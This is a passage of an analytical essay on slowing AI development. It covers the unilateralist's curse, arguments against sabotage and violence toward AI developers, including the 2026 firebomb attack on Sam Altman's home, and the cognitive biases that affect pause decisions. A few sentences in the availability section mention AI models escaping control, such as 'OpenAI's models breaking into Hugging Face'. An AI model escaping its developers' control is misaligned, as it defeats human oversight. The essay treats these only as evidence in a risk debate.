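In the general model, each of N people estimates the act's value as its true value V plus a random error. If V is negative, the chance that a given person wrongly thinks it positive is p = 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the chance that the error is below x. The chance that at least one person acts is then

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, each person is wrong about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 50 per cent.

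People considering sabotage are as likely to underrate it as to overrate it, but if one person can carry it out alone, those who underrate it can't prevent it by holding back. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting, which many others could have done but hadn't. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

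The 64 per cent figure holds only if the twenty friends make mistakes independently. Friends who read the same websites will tend to make the same mistakes, so the chance that at least one of them acts is lower, but their agreement is also weaker evidence that they are right.

The curse can also work in reverse, when one objector can block something that needs everyone's consent. An international slowdown that every AI power had to join would have this weakness.

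### Deferring to the group

The simplest remedy is for people to share their evidence before anyone acts. This is hard for would-be saboteurs, who have good reason to keep their plans secret. People may also still disagree after talking.

A person can also correct for the curse on their own, as sensible bidders do at auctions, where the winner is often whoever most overestimated the prize. They can assume that their own decision settles the matter, which would mean that everyone else who could have acted decided against it. That is evidence that the others saw a reason not to act. In one example, Bostrom and colleagues consider someone who would act on any estimate of the action's value above zero if no one else could act. They calculate that this person should require an estimate of 0.54 if one other person could also act, and of 1 if three others could.

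Under the third remedy, people keep their own beliefs but let the group decide, through existing laws, a majority vote or, if no vote is possible, an honest guess at how a vote would go. In the example of the 20 people, a majority would wrongly approve the act less than one time in a billion, provided their errors were independent.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the unilateralist's curse depends on people naively following their own impressions. The post describes researchers who can each publish a paper that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. If there are 15 researchers and each judges correctly 75 per cent of the time, a fully rational researcher who thinks the paper is beneficial should publish it only about 15 per cent of the time. The table shows the results for these figures.

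| How the 15 researchers decide | A harmful paper comes out | A beneficial paper stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own impression | 99% | Almost never |
| Each is fully rational but they don't talk | 43% | 18% |
| They take a majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Voting helps far more than reasoning alone does. Somebody angry or frightened enough to consider an attack would also probably not do the rational calculation.

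The main objection to deference is that brave individuals have often been right when the group was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, among others, and argues that people already face heavy pressure to conform. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse can be real even if it has sometimes offset too much deference.

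This objection has some force for whistleblowing but much less for sabotage. Tubman and Schindler rescued people from slavery and murder that were already happening, whereas an AI saboteur would have to rely on a contested forecast of harm and on a second forecast of how companies and governments would react.

The outcome of a vote also depends on who belongs to the group. If only people able to carry out an attack can vote, the group excludes everyone who rejected the idea early and never prepared for it, as well as the people the attack would affect. Including them would help Ellsberg's case, since many outsiders might have wanted the papers published, but would probably count heavily against a saboteur.

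### A company that alone thinks its system is safe

The same arithmetic applies to AI developers. Suppose that five companies could each build a dangerous system, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. There is then a 41 per cent chance that at least one builds it. Each company is also probably biased towards judging the system safe, because it stands to make a great deal of money if that is true.

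*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) argues that institutions keep the curse under control in many fields. A chemist who is too hopeful about a new drug can do little harm, because years of testing will follow. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and he places future AI in all three groups. He wants large technology companies to take the curse into account, because they can bring a product to huge numbers of people before any regulator responds.

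A company deciding whether to build a system should ask why its rivals haven't built it. If they lack the money or skill, their inaction is little evidence that the system is dangerous. If they could build it but think it too dangerous, their restraint is evidence against the company's own safety case. An outside body with the power to refuse permission would be a stronger safeguard, because it wouldn't depend on the most confident company doubting itself.

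*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a related problem, in which the developers most worried about catastrophe have the most reason to race if they believe they are safer than their rivals. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse, but Bostrom and his co-authors' version assumes that an act is equally good or bad whoever does it, whereas these developers race because they think it matters who wins. Several companies can each believe they are the safest, but they can't all be right.

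A company's poor judgement doesn't make a saboteur's any better, even if the saboteur claims only to be undoing the company's reckless decision. If both act alone, the result may be the damaging tug-of-war that Bostrom and colleagues warn about.

### The argument from extreme stakes

The moral case for private sabotage usually rests on the size of the danger. With about eight billion people alive today, an act that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, so even an act that killed somebody could seem justified. On this view, if extinction is near, anything that might help is permitted.

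The same multiplication also works against sabotage. If an attack raised the risk by one in a million, perhaps by discrediting people who want regulation or by driving research into secrecy, it would cause 8,000 deaths on average. Nobody can measure effects that small, or even tell whether they are good or bad, so the argument establishes only that the stakes are high.

Uncertainty about the danger further weakens the case for sabotage. As the break-even figures for a year's delay showed, a drastic act can look worthwhile to someone almost sure of doom and still be a terrible mistake. People with the highest estimates of the danger are the most likely to act and also the most likely to have overestimated it, for the reasons behind the unilateralist's curse.

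Another reply is that people have a right not to be killed or injured as a means to somebody else's plan. Many philosophers who defend such rights accept that they could be overridden to prevent a catastrophe, but usually only if the harm would certainly prevent it and nothing milder would work. The law of self-defence similarly allows force only against an imminent attack that can't be stopped any other way. An engineer training a model that might be dangerous isn't carrying out such an attack.

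Such a permission would also apply to everyone. Someone who thinks slowing AI will cause millions of deaths by delaying cures could use it to justify attacking people who campaign for a pause. The rule of law exists partly so that people with opposite and equally sincere fears don't settle their disagreement by force.

Finally, violence would probably fail. After an attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, Yudkowsky argued in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that stopping one executive, researcher or company would not change where AI is heading. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, for example, its owners would replace him, and if a company collapsed, others would buy the chips it would have used. Yudkowsky compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which doesn't work however certain the parent is of the diagnosis.

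People who think that a short delay can be worth a lot, as Grace does, can't accept all of this argument. But the point about replacement holds for them too, since a loss to one company may not delay AI development overall.

Some readers disliked the emphasis on violence not working, because it seemed to imply that violence would be fine if it did work. According to a comment on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky denied meaning this and referred people to his older essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". It argues that human brains are prone to invent noble reasons for harmful acts, so people should follow rules against such acts even when breaking the rules seems best.

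### Private violence and the enforcement of a treaty

Yudkowsky does want governments to be able to use force. He proposes a treaty to gather the chips used for large AI models into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If a country built an unsupervised data centre and diplomacy failed, the treaty's members would destroy it with conventional weapons. He first wrote about air strikes on data centres in *Time* magazine in 2023, and critics have often accused him of inciting terrorism.

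He answers that lawful force is predictable and avoidable, because people can learn the rules and have nothing to fear if they follow them. Following rules doesn't protect anyone from an attack by a stranger. Lawful force can also apply everywhere, whereas a person who attacks one data centre leaves all the others running. These differences answer the charge that he is encouraging private violence.

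They don't show that the air strikes would be lawful or wise. A treaty normally binds only the countries that join it, so bombing a holdout would need some other legal basis. Yudkowsky gives North Korea as an example and says he doesn't think it would retaliate with nuclear weapons. If it did, the harm would be far greater than anything a private saboteur could do. A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* objected that states don't always use force predictably, and that rebels sometimes respect the law more than the government does, as Parliament arguably did in its war against Charles I.

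The two best-known pause campaigns also reject violence. PauseAI organises lawful protests and asks participants to stay peaceful. Stop AI has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices as nonviolent civil disobedience, and its members accept arrest for it. Yudkowsky writes that the movement's leaders are begging their followers not to be violent. One commenter repeated hearsay that both groups had rejected the April suspect's open interest in violence.

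### What radical tactics do to a movement

A saboteur who accepts that one attack won't stop AI may still hope the attack will help more moderate campaigners. Sociologists call an extreme group's influence on the rest of its movement the radical flank effect. An extreme group could help moderates by making them look reasonable, or hurt them through guilt by association.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports the best-known experiments, which involved 2,772 participants. Participants first read about a group of animal rights or climate activists that was either peaceful or used tactics such as damaging property. They then read about a moderate group, whose description was always the same. In the climate experiment, average support for the moderates was 73.2 when the first group was destructive and 69.3 when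 it was peaceful. A radical agenda without radical tactics made little difference to support for the moderates. The destructive groups themselves lost support.

Simpson and colleagues warn that their design may favour a positive result, because people read about the two groups in quick succession and could easily compare them. Outside an experiment, opponents may persuade the public that the two groups are the same. People who want AI developed without restraint have an obvious reason to try this.

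A larger experiment, described in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found the opposite. In it, 8,001 people in France read about protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the group, willingness to join the movement and support for climate policies. The extreme protests did not help moderates either. *The Radical Flank* reports two smaller experiments, only one of which found that a radical flank helped moderates.

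Other research suggests that extreme tactics hurt the activists' reputation but not support for their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes studies of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme tactics made participants think worse of the protesters. The studies found no evidence that participants turned against climate action.

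Some evidence also comes from a real campaign. In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway for a week in 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. But those protests were nonviolent, and we can't infer much from any of this research about reactions to an attempt to kill someone, which would probably provoke more disgust than a blocked road or a damaged building.

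The research usually cited on serious violence is by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. About 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. They attributed the difference mainly to far more people being willing to join a peaceful movement.

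Critics reply that rebels tend to take up arms against the harshest governments, where peaceful protest might have failed too, and that the data may leave out small nonviolent campaigns that collapsed early. Many of the campaigns counted as nonviolent also included riots. The sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in 2018 that such unarmed violence often accompanied moves towards democracy. Chenoweth has since reported that success rates fell sharply for both violent and nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s, though nonviolent ones still succeeded more often.

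The case for violence is also weaker for slowing AI than it was in many of the campaigns Chenoweth and Stephan studied. A dictator's opponents may have no legal way to remove him, while people who want AI slowed in a democracy can vote, lobby and sue. The critics' best examples are mass uprisings, which have little in common with an attack by one person.

### Attacks and threats in 2025 and 2026

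OpenAI locked down its San Francisco office in 2025 after a threat from someone previously linked to an anti-AI group, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman's home attacked with Molotov Cocktail*. On 10 April 2026, a man threw a firebomb at Altman's home, causing minor damage but no injuries. Police soon arrested a 20-year-old outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn the building down.

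Prosecutors say he feared AI would cause human extinction. Investigators reportedly found a document that described a plan to kill Altman and listed other senior people in AI. Israel National News' *Assassination attempt targets Jewish OpenAI CEO* reports that police detained two other people over a separate shooting at the house, and that it was unclear whether the incidents were connected.

In June, police were trying to identify a woman who might have helped the suspect, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*. In July, with the accusations still unproven, a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, where prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial. New details about his mental health also emerged in court, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*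 (2026).

Altman called for a calmer debate about AI. In a blog post, he acknowledged that some criticism of the industry came from sincere concern, as The News International's *Man arrested for allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman’s house* reports. Some commentators blamed people who warn about extinction for the attack. Yudkowsky replied that a movement's leaders should urge followers to be peaceful but can't prevent every disturbed person from acting, and that society shouldn't let such people decide what others may say. He also thought the attack had harmed his cause.

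No poll seems to have measured opinion just before and after the attack, so nobody can say how much harm it did. AI was already unpopular. The AI Policy Institute's survey two months later still found voters in favour of mandatory safety standards, so the attack hadn't destroyed support for regulation. This doesn't show that the attack helped, because voters may have held the same view before it.

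## Biases for and against slowing down

Few people who worry about AI think of attacking anyone, but they can still misjudge a peaceful slowdown, and so can its opponents. Psychologists call an error that pushes many people's judgements the same way a "bias". They found the main biases by asking people, often students, about things like investments, vaccines and library rules. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on slowing AI, so any claim about how these biases affect that choice is an inference.

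### Status quo bias

Status quo bias is a preference for the current state of affairs that its merits do not justify. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students at Boston University and Harvard a series of imaginary decisions. In one, the students had to choose how to invest an inheritance. Some read that they had inherited a sum to invest as they liked, and others that much of it was already in one of the investments. Both groups had the same options, and switching cost almost nothing.

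Students usually chose an option more often when it was already in place. Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimate that if two options are equally popular, making one the status quo raises its share of choices from 50 to about 59 per cent. With four equally popular options, the status quo's share rises from 25 to 38.5 per cent. The students never had more than four options in these questions, but if the same formula held for ten, roughly the number of possible responses to AI, the status quo would get about 25 per cent of choices and each of the others about 8. The bias was weaker when people had strong preferences, so it should matter most for voters and officials who haven't made up their minds about AI.

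In another question, students had to decide how to divide scarce water between a town and nearby farmers. They gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet if the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 if the previous commissioner had given it 300,000. People deciding how fast AI should advance may similarly start from its present speed and adjust too little.

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original study's questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans. They found status quo bias when people divided a road-safety budget, chose investments or chose between college jobs, but hardly at all when they chose the colour of a car. They also calculated that the original study had, on average, only a 57 per cent chance of detecting effects of the size it reported, so its general finding deserves more trust than its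 exact figures.

Preferring the status quo can also be sensible, because change costs money and can go wrong. Xiao and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the result with cars, since changing the colour of a car on order is easy and has a predictable result. A pause on AI would be expensive and its effects uncertain, so reluctance to try one isn't necessarily a bias.

### Which status quo?

AI companies release more capable models every few months, so someone may see continued development as the status quo. Status quo bias then counts against a pause. Someone else may see the status quo as a world without superintelligence, in which case the same bias favours a pause. Both descriptions of the present are accurate, so the direction of the bias depends on which one a person has in mind.

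Car insurance choices show how much the starting point matters. Xiao and colleagues describe a study of drivers in two American states who could choose between a policy with a full right to sue after an accident and a cheaper one with a limited right. In Pennsylvania, where drivers had the full right unless they gave it up, 75 per cent kept it. In New Jersey, where they had to pay extra to get it, only 20 per cent chose it.

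People also tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. Patt and Zeckhauser, in *Behavioral Perceptions and Policies Toward the Environment*, report that people demand two to five times as much money to accept a decline in environmental quality as they would pay for an equal improvement. With AI, a voter who compares its risks with today's level of danger might demand very large benefits before accepting any more danger, while one who already counts on AI to cure cancer might demand a very large gain in safety before agreeing to wait.

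After a few years, a pause will become the status quo, so the status quo bias that made it hard to start will also make it hard to end. This gives some support to Bostrom's worry that a temporary ban could become permanent, although AI companies would have strong reasons to campaign against the ban. People can check their own thinking for this bias with the reversal test, by considering whether a change in the opposite direction would also be bad, and if so why.

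### Omission bias

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 students to imagine a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the disease completely but has side effects that kill some children. The students had to name the highest death rate from the vaccine at which the government should still make it compulsory.

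Any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000 would save lives overall. But 23 per cent of the students would accept no deaths from the vaccine, and another 57 per cent set a limit between 1 and 8. Only 9 per cent set it at 9 or 10. In a pilot study, several people said they would feel more responsible for a child killed by the vaccine than for one killed by the disease.

A smaller experiment tested the effect of missing information. The average limit fell from about 5.6 deaths in 10,000 to about 4.5 when Ritov and Baron added that only certain children were vulnerable to the side effects and that no available test could identify them, though the overall risk was unchanged. Uncertainty about who was vulnerable to the disease made no significant difference.

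If people think about AI in this way, they will count unanswered questions about the side effects of a pause heavily against it and mostly ignore equally serious questions about continuing development. The effect should reverse when a company is deciding whether to launch a powerful model, because launching is then the act, and unanswered questions about the model should favour waiting.

Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether studies like these show either an omission or a bias. For example, some of Ritov and Baron's students objected to the government forcing parents to vaccinate, which is different from preferring inaction. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combines results from 21 samples and reports an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. Tests for publication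 bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, gave mixed results.

The effect in that analysis was stronger for moral judgements and blame than for decisions. This difference may not matter much in politics, because politicians often base their decisions on what they expect to be blamed for.

### When someone must act to keep things as they are

Doing nothing usually leaves things as they are, which makes omission bias and status quo bias hard to tell apart. With AI they can conflict, because companies may build superintelligence and transform the world unless governments act to prevent it.

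Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, studied this kind of conflict by asking 50 people to choose between pairs of options, such as two student-loan plans or two sets of library rules. In some versions, the existing arrangement would continue unless the person acted, and in others it would change unless the person objected. The researchers compared answers across versions to separate status-quo bias from omission bias.

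When people changed their answer depending on which option required action, 72 per cent of the changes favoured inaction. Changes that depended on which option was already in place favoured the existing arrangement 51 per cent of the time, which is about chance, but that share was 62 per cent when both options required people to act.

This is probably the closest laboratory parallel to a slowdown. It implies that many people would let AI development continue, however much it changed the world, because stopping it requires action. But the choices of 50 people about library rules are weak evidence of how governments would respond to a risk of extinction.

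Another experiment, with 20 students, suggests why people might prefer not to act. In one story, an investment manager asks Frank and Henry whether they object to switching their shares. Frank lets the switch happen, while Henry objects and keeps his shares. Each later finds that he would have been $1,200 better off if he had made the opposite choice. Across this and four similar stories, 14 students mostly thought the person who acted to prevent a change would feel worse, and four mostly thought the opposite. A minister who blocked an AI project and later learnt that it would have cured a disease would be in Henry's position.

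What counts as acting depends on who is deciding and what the law requires:

| Decision | If nobody acts | Omission bias favours | Status quo bias favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legislature that sees steady AI progress as normal considers a pause | Development continues | Development | Development |
| A legislature that sees a world without superintelligence as normal considers a pause | Development continues | Development | A pause |
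| A company considers building its first potentially dangerous system | There is no such system | Restraint | Restraint |
| An agency must approve each large training run | The run doesn't start | Restraint | Whatever the agency usually does |
| A legislature considers ending a long-standing pause | The pause continues | The pause | The pause |

A licensing law could therefore make omission bias favor slowing down instead of hindering it. If companies needed permission for each large training run, officials could slow AI simply by not approving it. People who want a slowdown may welcome this, but the same bias would also delay safe and useful systems. Officials would fear blame for approving a system that caused a disaster more than for delaying one that led to a cure, since few patients would know that the cure could have come sooner.

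Omission bias isn't universal either. Ritov and Baron mention earlier work in which people responsible for others showed the opposite bias, preferring to act. A president who feels responsible for the country's safety might therefore be more willing to intervene than a voter answering a survey.

### Action bias

People often prefer to act even when doing nothing would be better. Patt and Zeckhauser (2000), in *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions*, describe this as a useful habit that people carry into situations where the usual reasons for it don't apply. In their surveys, people who could help one of two environmental sites chose to improve one rather than stop the other from deteriorating, although it was arbitrary which site was which. Some chose a gain even when it meant imposing a loss.

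Action bias could favour AI development, because development can bring visible improvements such as new medicines, while a slowdown at best prevents something bad. A waiting period may seem especially unattractive because it sounds like idleness, even if safety researchers are busy throughout. But after a frightening accident, the same bias could favour a moratorium, because imposing one would be a way to act.

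In four experiments, Sunderrajan and Albarracín (2021, *Are actions better than inactions?*) found a similar preference: people with no other information rated actions more highly than inactions and were more likely to choose them. This seems to contradict omission bias, but Ritov and Baron's vaccination studies asked people to risk causing a death. People may like to act when they expect a gain and hesitate when they might cause harm. If so, support for a pause could depend on whether people see it mainly as making them safer or as denying someone a medical treatment.

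The best-known evidence for action bias comes from football. Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues, in *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers*, analysed 286 penalty kicks and calculated that goalkeepers would do best to stay in the centre of the goal, but they almost always jumped to one side. However, Singh and Mukherjee (2026), in *Replication*, concluded that jumping is not a poor choice, so its frequency is no sign of bias. Researchers disagree about the best way to face even a penalty, and they will find it much harder to show that a government's choice about AI results from bias.

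### Optimism and motivated reasoning

In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were more likely than others to experience good events and less likely to experience bad ones. Many later studies found the same pattern, which psychologists call optimism bias. In 2011 Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued that some of it might be a statistical illusion. If a disease strikes 5 per cent of people, most people really do have a below-average chance of getting it.

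AI developers may be too optimistic about their own safety work, which would lead them to see too little need for a slowdown. Supporters of a halt may also be too optimistic about the chance that rival governments will agree, that inspectors will catch cheats, or that researchers will solve the safety problems in the time available.

Overconfidence is a related problem that doesn't favour either side. In the chapter on environmental policy, Patt and Zeckhauser describe asking thousands of people for ranges that should contain the true value of quantities such as the length of the Congo River 98 per cent of the time. The true value fell outside the range more than a third of the time. Studies of financial analysts and energy forecasters have found similar errors. People who are sure that AI is safe, or that it will kill everyone, should probably consider a wider range of outcomes.

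Motivated reasoning means judging evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. In experiments from the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of people read about a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One played the injured man and the other played the driver he was suing. Both predicted how much a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. The injured side's predictions were about $18,500 higher than the other side's when the pairs learnt their roles before reading the case, and about $7,000 higher when they learnt their roles afterwards.

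The researchers found something similar in real pay negotiations in Pennsylvania, where teachers' unions and school boards chose different neighbouring districts as the fair comparison. People who have a stake in AI before they read about its dangers may make the same mistake. Grace mentions the hope of escaping death from old age, and also that building a mind out of mathematics is so interesting that it can be hard to feel one shouldn't take part. These motives would bias people against a slowdown, but a campaigner who has spent ten years warning of disaster also has reasons to dismiss reassuring evidence.

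Even people who sincerely intend to slow down later may not do so. Patt and Zeckhauser describe how people commit to protecting the environment in the future, then put it off again when the time comes. Bostrom's plan to pause only after reaching AGI has this weakness. Patt and Zeckhauser suggest using legislation to bind one's future self, because repealing a law is harder than failing to pass one.

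### Vivid incidents and unfamiliar risks

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In a 1973 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman played people recorded lists of men's and women's names. Each list had slightly fewer names of one sex, but those names were more famous. Of 99 people, 80 wrongly thought the sex with the more famous names was more numerous. Later experiments have reproduced the effect.

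The effect seems to influence environmental policy too. Patt and Zeckhauser note that climate change gained attention in Washington in the summer of 1988, when most of the United States was unusually hot and fires burned much of Yellowstone National Park. Europe was unusually cold that summer. Campaigners can also exploit the effect. In 1998, while President Clinton was on holiday on Martha's Vineyard, an environmental group released a video of rising seas flooding the island. Forecasters expected a major hurricane to hit it the next day.

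Availability bias probably weakens support for a slowdown in quiet periods, because nobody can remember an AI catastrophe that killed millions. Support probably grows after a dramatic incident, such as OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. But a dramatic cure developed with AI would make the technology's benefits more vivid, and the firebomb attack on Altman's home may have made some people more distrustful of campaigners for a slowdown.

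Some change of mind after an incident is reasonable, because incidents are evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that companies can't control their models, and that a serious escape is twice as likely if they can't. After an escape, their estimate should rise to about 33 per cent. If it jumps to 80 per cent, the vividness of the escape probably accounts for part of the increase. If it doesn't change at all, they may be ignoring evidence.

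People also fear some kinds of danger more than expected deaths alone would justify. In 1987 the psychologist Paul Slovic reported that students and members of the League of Women Voters had ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts had ranked it twentieth. Slovic found that people were especially afraid of risks that seemed catastrophic and beyond their control, and that unfamiliar risks formed a separate category. Katherine Fox-Glassman and Elke Weber found similar dimensions when they repeated the earlier research in 2016.

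Superintelligence is unfamiliar, potentially catastrophic and hard for ordinary people to control, so dread of it should usually favour a slowdown. Patt and Zeckhauser add that societies often prefer old risks they understand to new ones that may be smaller. People are used to cancer and old age, so they may undervalue what advanced AI could do about them. But using a chatbot every day could make AI feel familiar and harmless, and people may dread a rival country getting superintelligence first.

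Dread is sometimes justified. A danger that could kill everyone at once is worse in some ways than one that kills the same number of people over centuries, because nobody would be left to recover or learn from it. An expert who counts only expected deaths may leave out something the public is right to care about.

### Bias and incentive

An AI executive who opposes a pause may not be biased. Suppose a one-year pause would lower the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point, but would reduce the value of her shares by $20 million. If she cares only about herself, the pause is worthwhile only if she values her own life at more than $2 billion. For an equally self-interested worker who would lose $1,000, the threshold is $100,000, so the two can agree completely about the danger and still want opposite policies.

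A researcher who loves building AI may understand the risk and decide the work is worth the risk to him. This may be selfish, but it isn't a reasoning error. People who work on AI safety have incentives too, since their funding and influence may depend on others taking the danger seriously.

The vaccine industry shows how an incentive can look like omission bias. Ritov and Baron explain that American law held manufacturers liable for harm from vaccines they made, but not for harm from never making one. In 1987 Lederle, the only American maker of a vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, set aside 70 per cent of the vaccine's price for legal claims. Many people might die if a company abandoned such a vaccine, but the company could be calculating its own interests correctly.

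Bias and incentives need different remedies. Clearer evidence or a better description of the choice may help someone who has misjudged the danger, but it won't help with an executive who already understands the danger and expects to profit anyway. A government would have to change what she stands to gain or lose, perhaps by making companies liable for more of the harm, or take the decision away from her.

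Incentives can distort honest beliefs, so the two are hard to separate in practice. Babcock's participants would have earned more by predicting the judge's award accurately, but being given a side still skewed their predictions. Similarly, an executive's shares in her company may be part of the reason she sincerely believes its models are safe.

### Why naming a bias doesn't settle the argument

People who want to slow AI can accuse their opponents of optimism and motivated reasoning, and their opponents can accuse them of status quo bias and dread. Patt and Zeckhauser describe a similar stalemate over climate change. Many economists expected gradual change and recommended gradual measures, while many ecologists feared hidden thresholds and wanted urgent action. Each side tended to think it was being rational and that the other's discipline had narrowed its view.

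Knowing that someone is biased isn't enough to tell whether they are right about slowing AI development. Someone who fears AI only because of a film may be right by luck, and a careful analyst with no stake in the outcome may be wrong. Nobody has measured how strong the opposing biases are in this debate, so it isn't safe to assume that they cancel out.

Evidence of bias matters more when people rely on somebody's judgement instead of checking the argument. If an executive owns shares in her company and says only that she is confident its next model is safe, her shares are a good reason to give her confidence less weight. If she publishes tests that other researchers can repeat, her shares are a reason to check the tests carefully, but only the results can show whether she is right.

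## Biases that favour drastic action

The commitment problem can give a declining state a rational reason to attack a rival, but leaders may also attack when their own estimates don't justify it. Psychologists have found several errors that make a risky or aggressive choice look better than it is, especially to people who think they are about to lose something.

### Gambling to avoid a loss

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72 per cent preferred to save 200 for certain. Another 155 students read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths.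 Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78 per cent chose the gamble.

University teachers and doctors reversed their choices in the same way when only the wording changed. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues retested 13 psychological effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, and this effect was one of the ten that replicated consistently. However, replications have usually found a smaller effect than the original study did.

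Tversky and Kahneman explain the result with prospect theory, which they had published in 1979. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from some reference point, usually their present situation. Each further loss hurts less than the one before, so losing 100 feels less than twice as bad as losing 50. People also give too little weight to outcomes that are likely but not certain, which makes a sure loss seem especially bad. A gamble with a chance p of outcome x and a chance q of outcome y feels worth

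π(p) × v(x) + π(q) × v(y)

where v is how good or bad an outcome feels and π is the weight a person gives to its probability.

A government that believes it is losing an AI race might expect a negotiated slowdown to leave its rival permanently ahead, which it counts as a certain loss of 50. It expects sabotage either to restore the balance without loss or to start a war, which it counts as a loss of 100. Sabotage then has the lower expected loss only if the chance of war is below 50 per cent. But in 1992 Tversky and Kahneman used students' choices between gambles to estimate how people value losses and weigh probabilities. A government that did both as those students did would accept a chance of war of up to about 64 per cent. That figure is not a forecast, because the students were choosing between imaginary sums of money.

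An adviser could truthfully describe the same slowdown as a way to save half of what the country might lose. If ministers respond as the students did, they will then be more likely to choose it.

The leading country can also feel that it is facing a loss. In *Hawkish Biases* (2009), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon point out that people seem to get used to gains faster than losses. If one country takes territory from another, it soon thinks of the territory as its own, while the loser still thinks of it as stolen. They argue that both countries may then take large risks to avoid a loss. Similarly, a country that has led in AI for two years may see its lead as normal, while a rival that expected to be ahead by now may see it as a loss.

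The appeal of certainty could favour sabotage in another way. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study of an imaginary vaccine that cut the chance of catching a disease from 20 to 10 per cent. People liked it more when told that it gave full protection against one of two equally common strains than when told that it worked in half of all cases. Destroying a rival's largest data centre would eliminate one source of danger, while inspections would reduce the danger from many sites. The attack might seem more valuable even if both lowered the total risk by the same amount.

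### Why hawks may be too persuasive

Kahneman and Renshon imagine a leader advised by a hawk, who distrusts the enemy and is ready to use force, and a dove, who favours cooperation. They argue that nearly all the biases psychologists have recently discovered would make the hawk more convincing than the evidence warrants.

Overconfidence is one bias that favours drastic action. In an experiment by Dominic Johnson and colleagues, each player ran an imaginary country and could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing in each of six rounds. Before playing, they ranked themselves against the other players. Players generally overrated themselves, and those who launched unprovoked attacks were especially likely to have done so, although this second result was statistically significant only for men.

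Overconfidence about sabotage could lead a government to accept too high a risk of war. In the earlier example, a government that gave sabotage a 50 per cent chance of working could accept up to a 10 per cent chance of war. If the true chance of success were only 20 per cent, the limit would be 4 per cent. Overconfidence can also make a slowdown harder to negotiate. Kahneman and Renshon cite research in which overconfident negotiators made fewer concessions and reached deadlock more often.

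People also tend to explain others' behaviour by character and overlook circumstances, a bias psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. In a 1967 experiment, Edward Jones and Victor Harris had people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guess the writers' real views. Readers tended to think an essay reflected its writer's own views even when they knew the writer had been assigned a side.

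An official who makes this mistake might take a rival's new data centre as proof of a bid for dominance, although the company building it may just have more customers. People often make the opposite error when an enemy does something friendly. If China offered to slow down, American officials might say that a shortage of chips had forced it to, and not change their view of its intentions. Thinking for longer may not correct these errors. In a computer game, players who spent several minutes imagining the other players' motives became more suspicious of them and more confident in their mistaken judgements.

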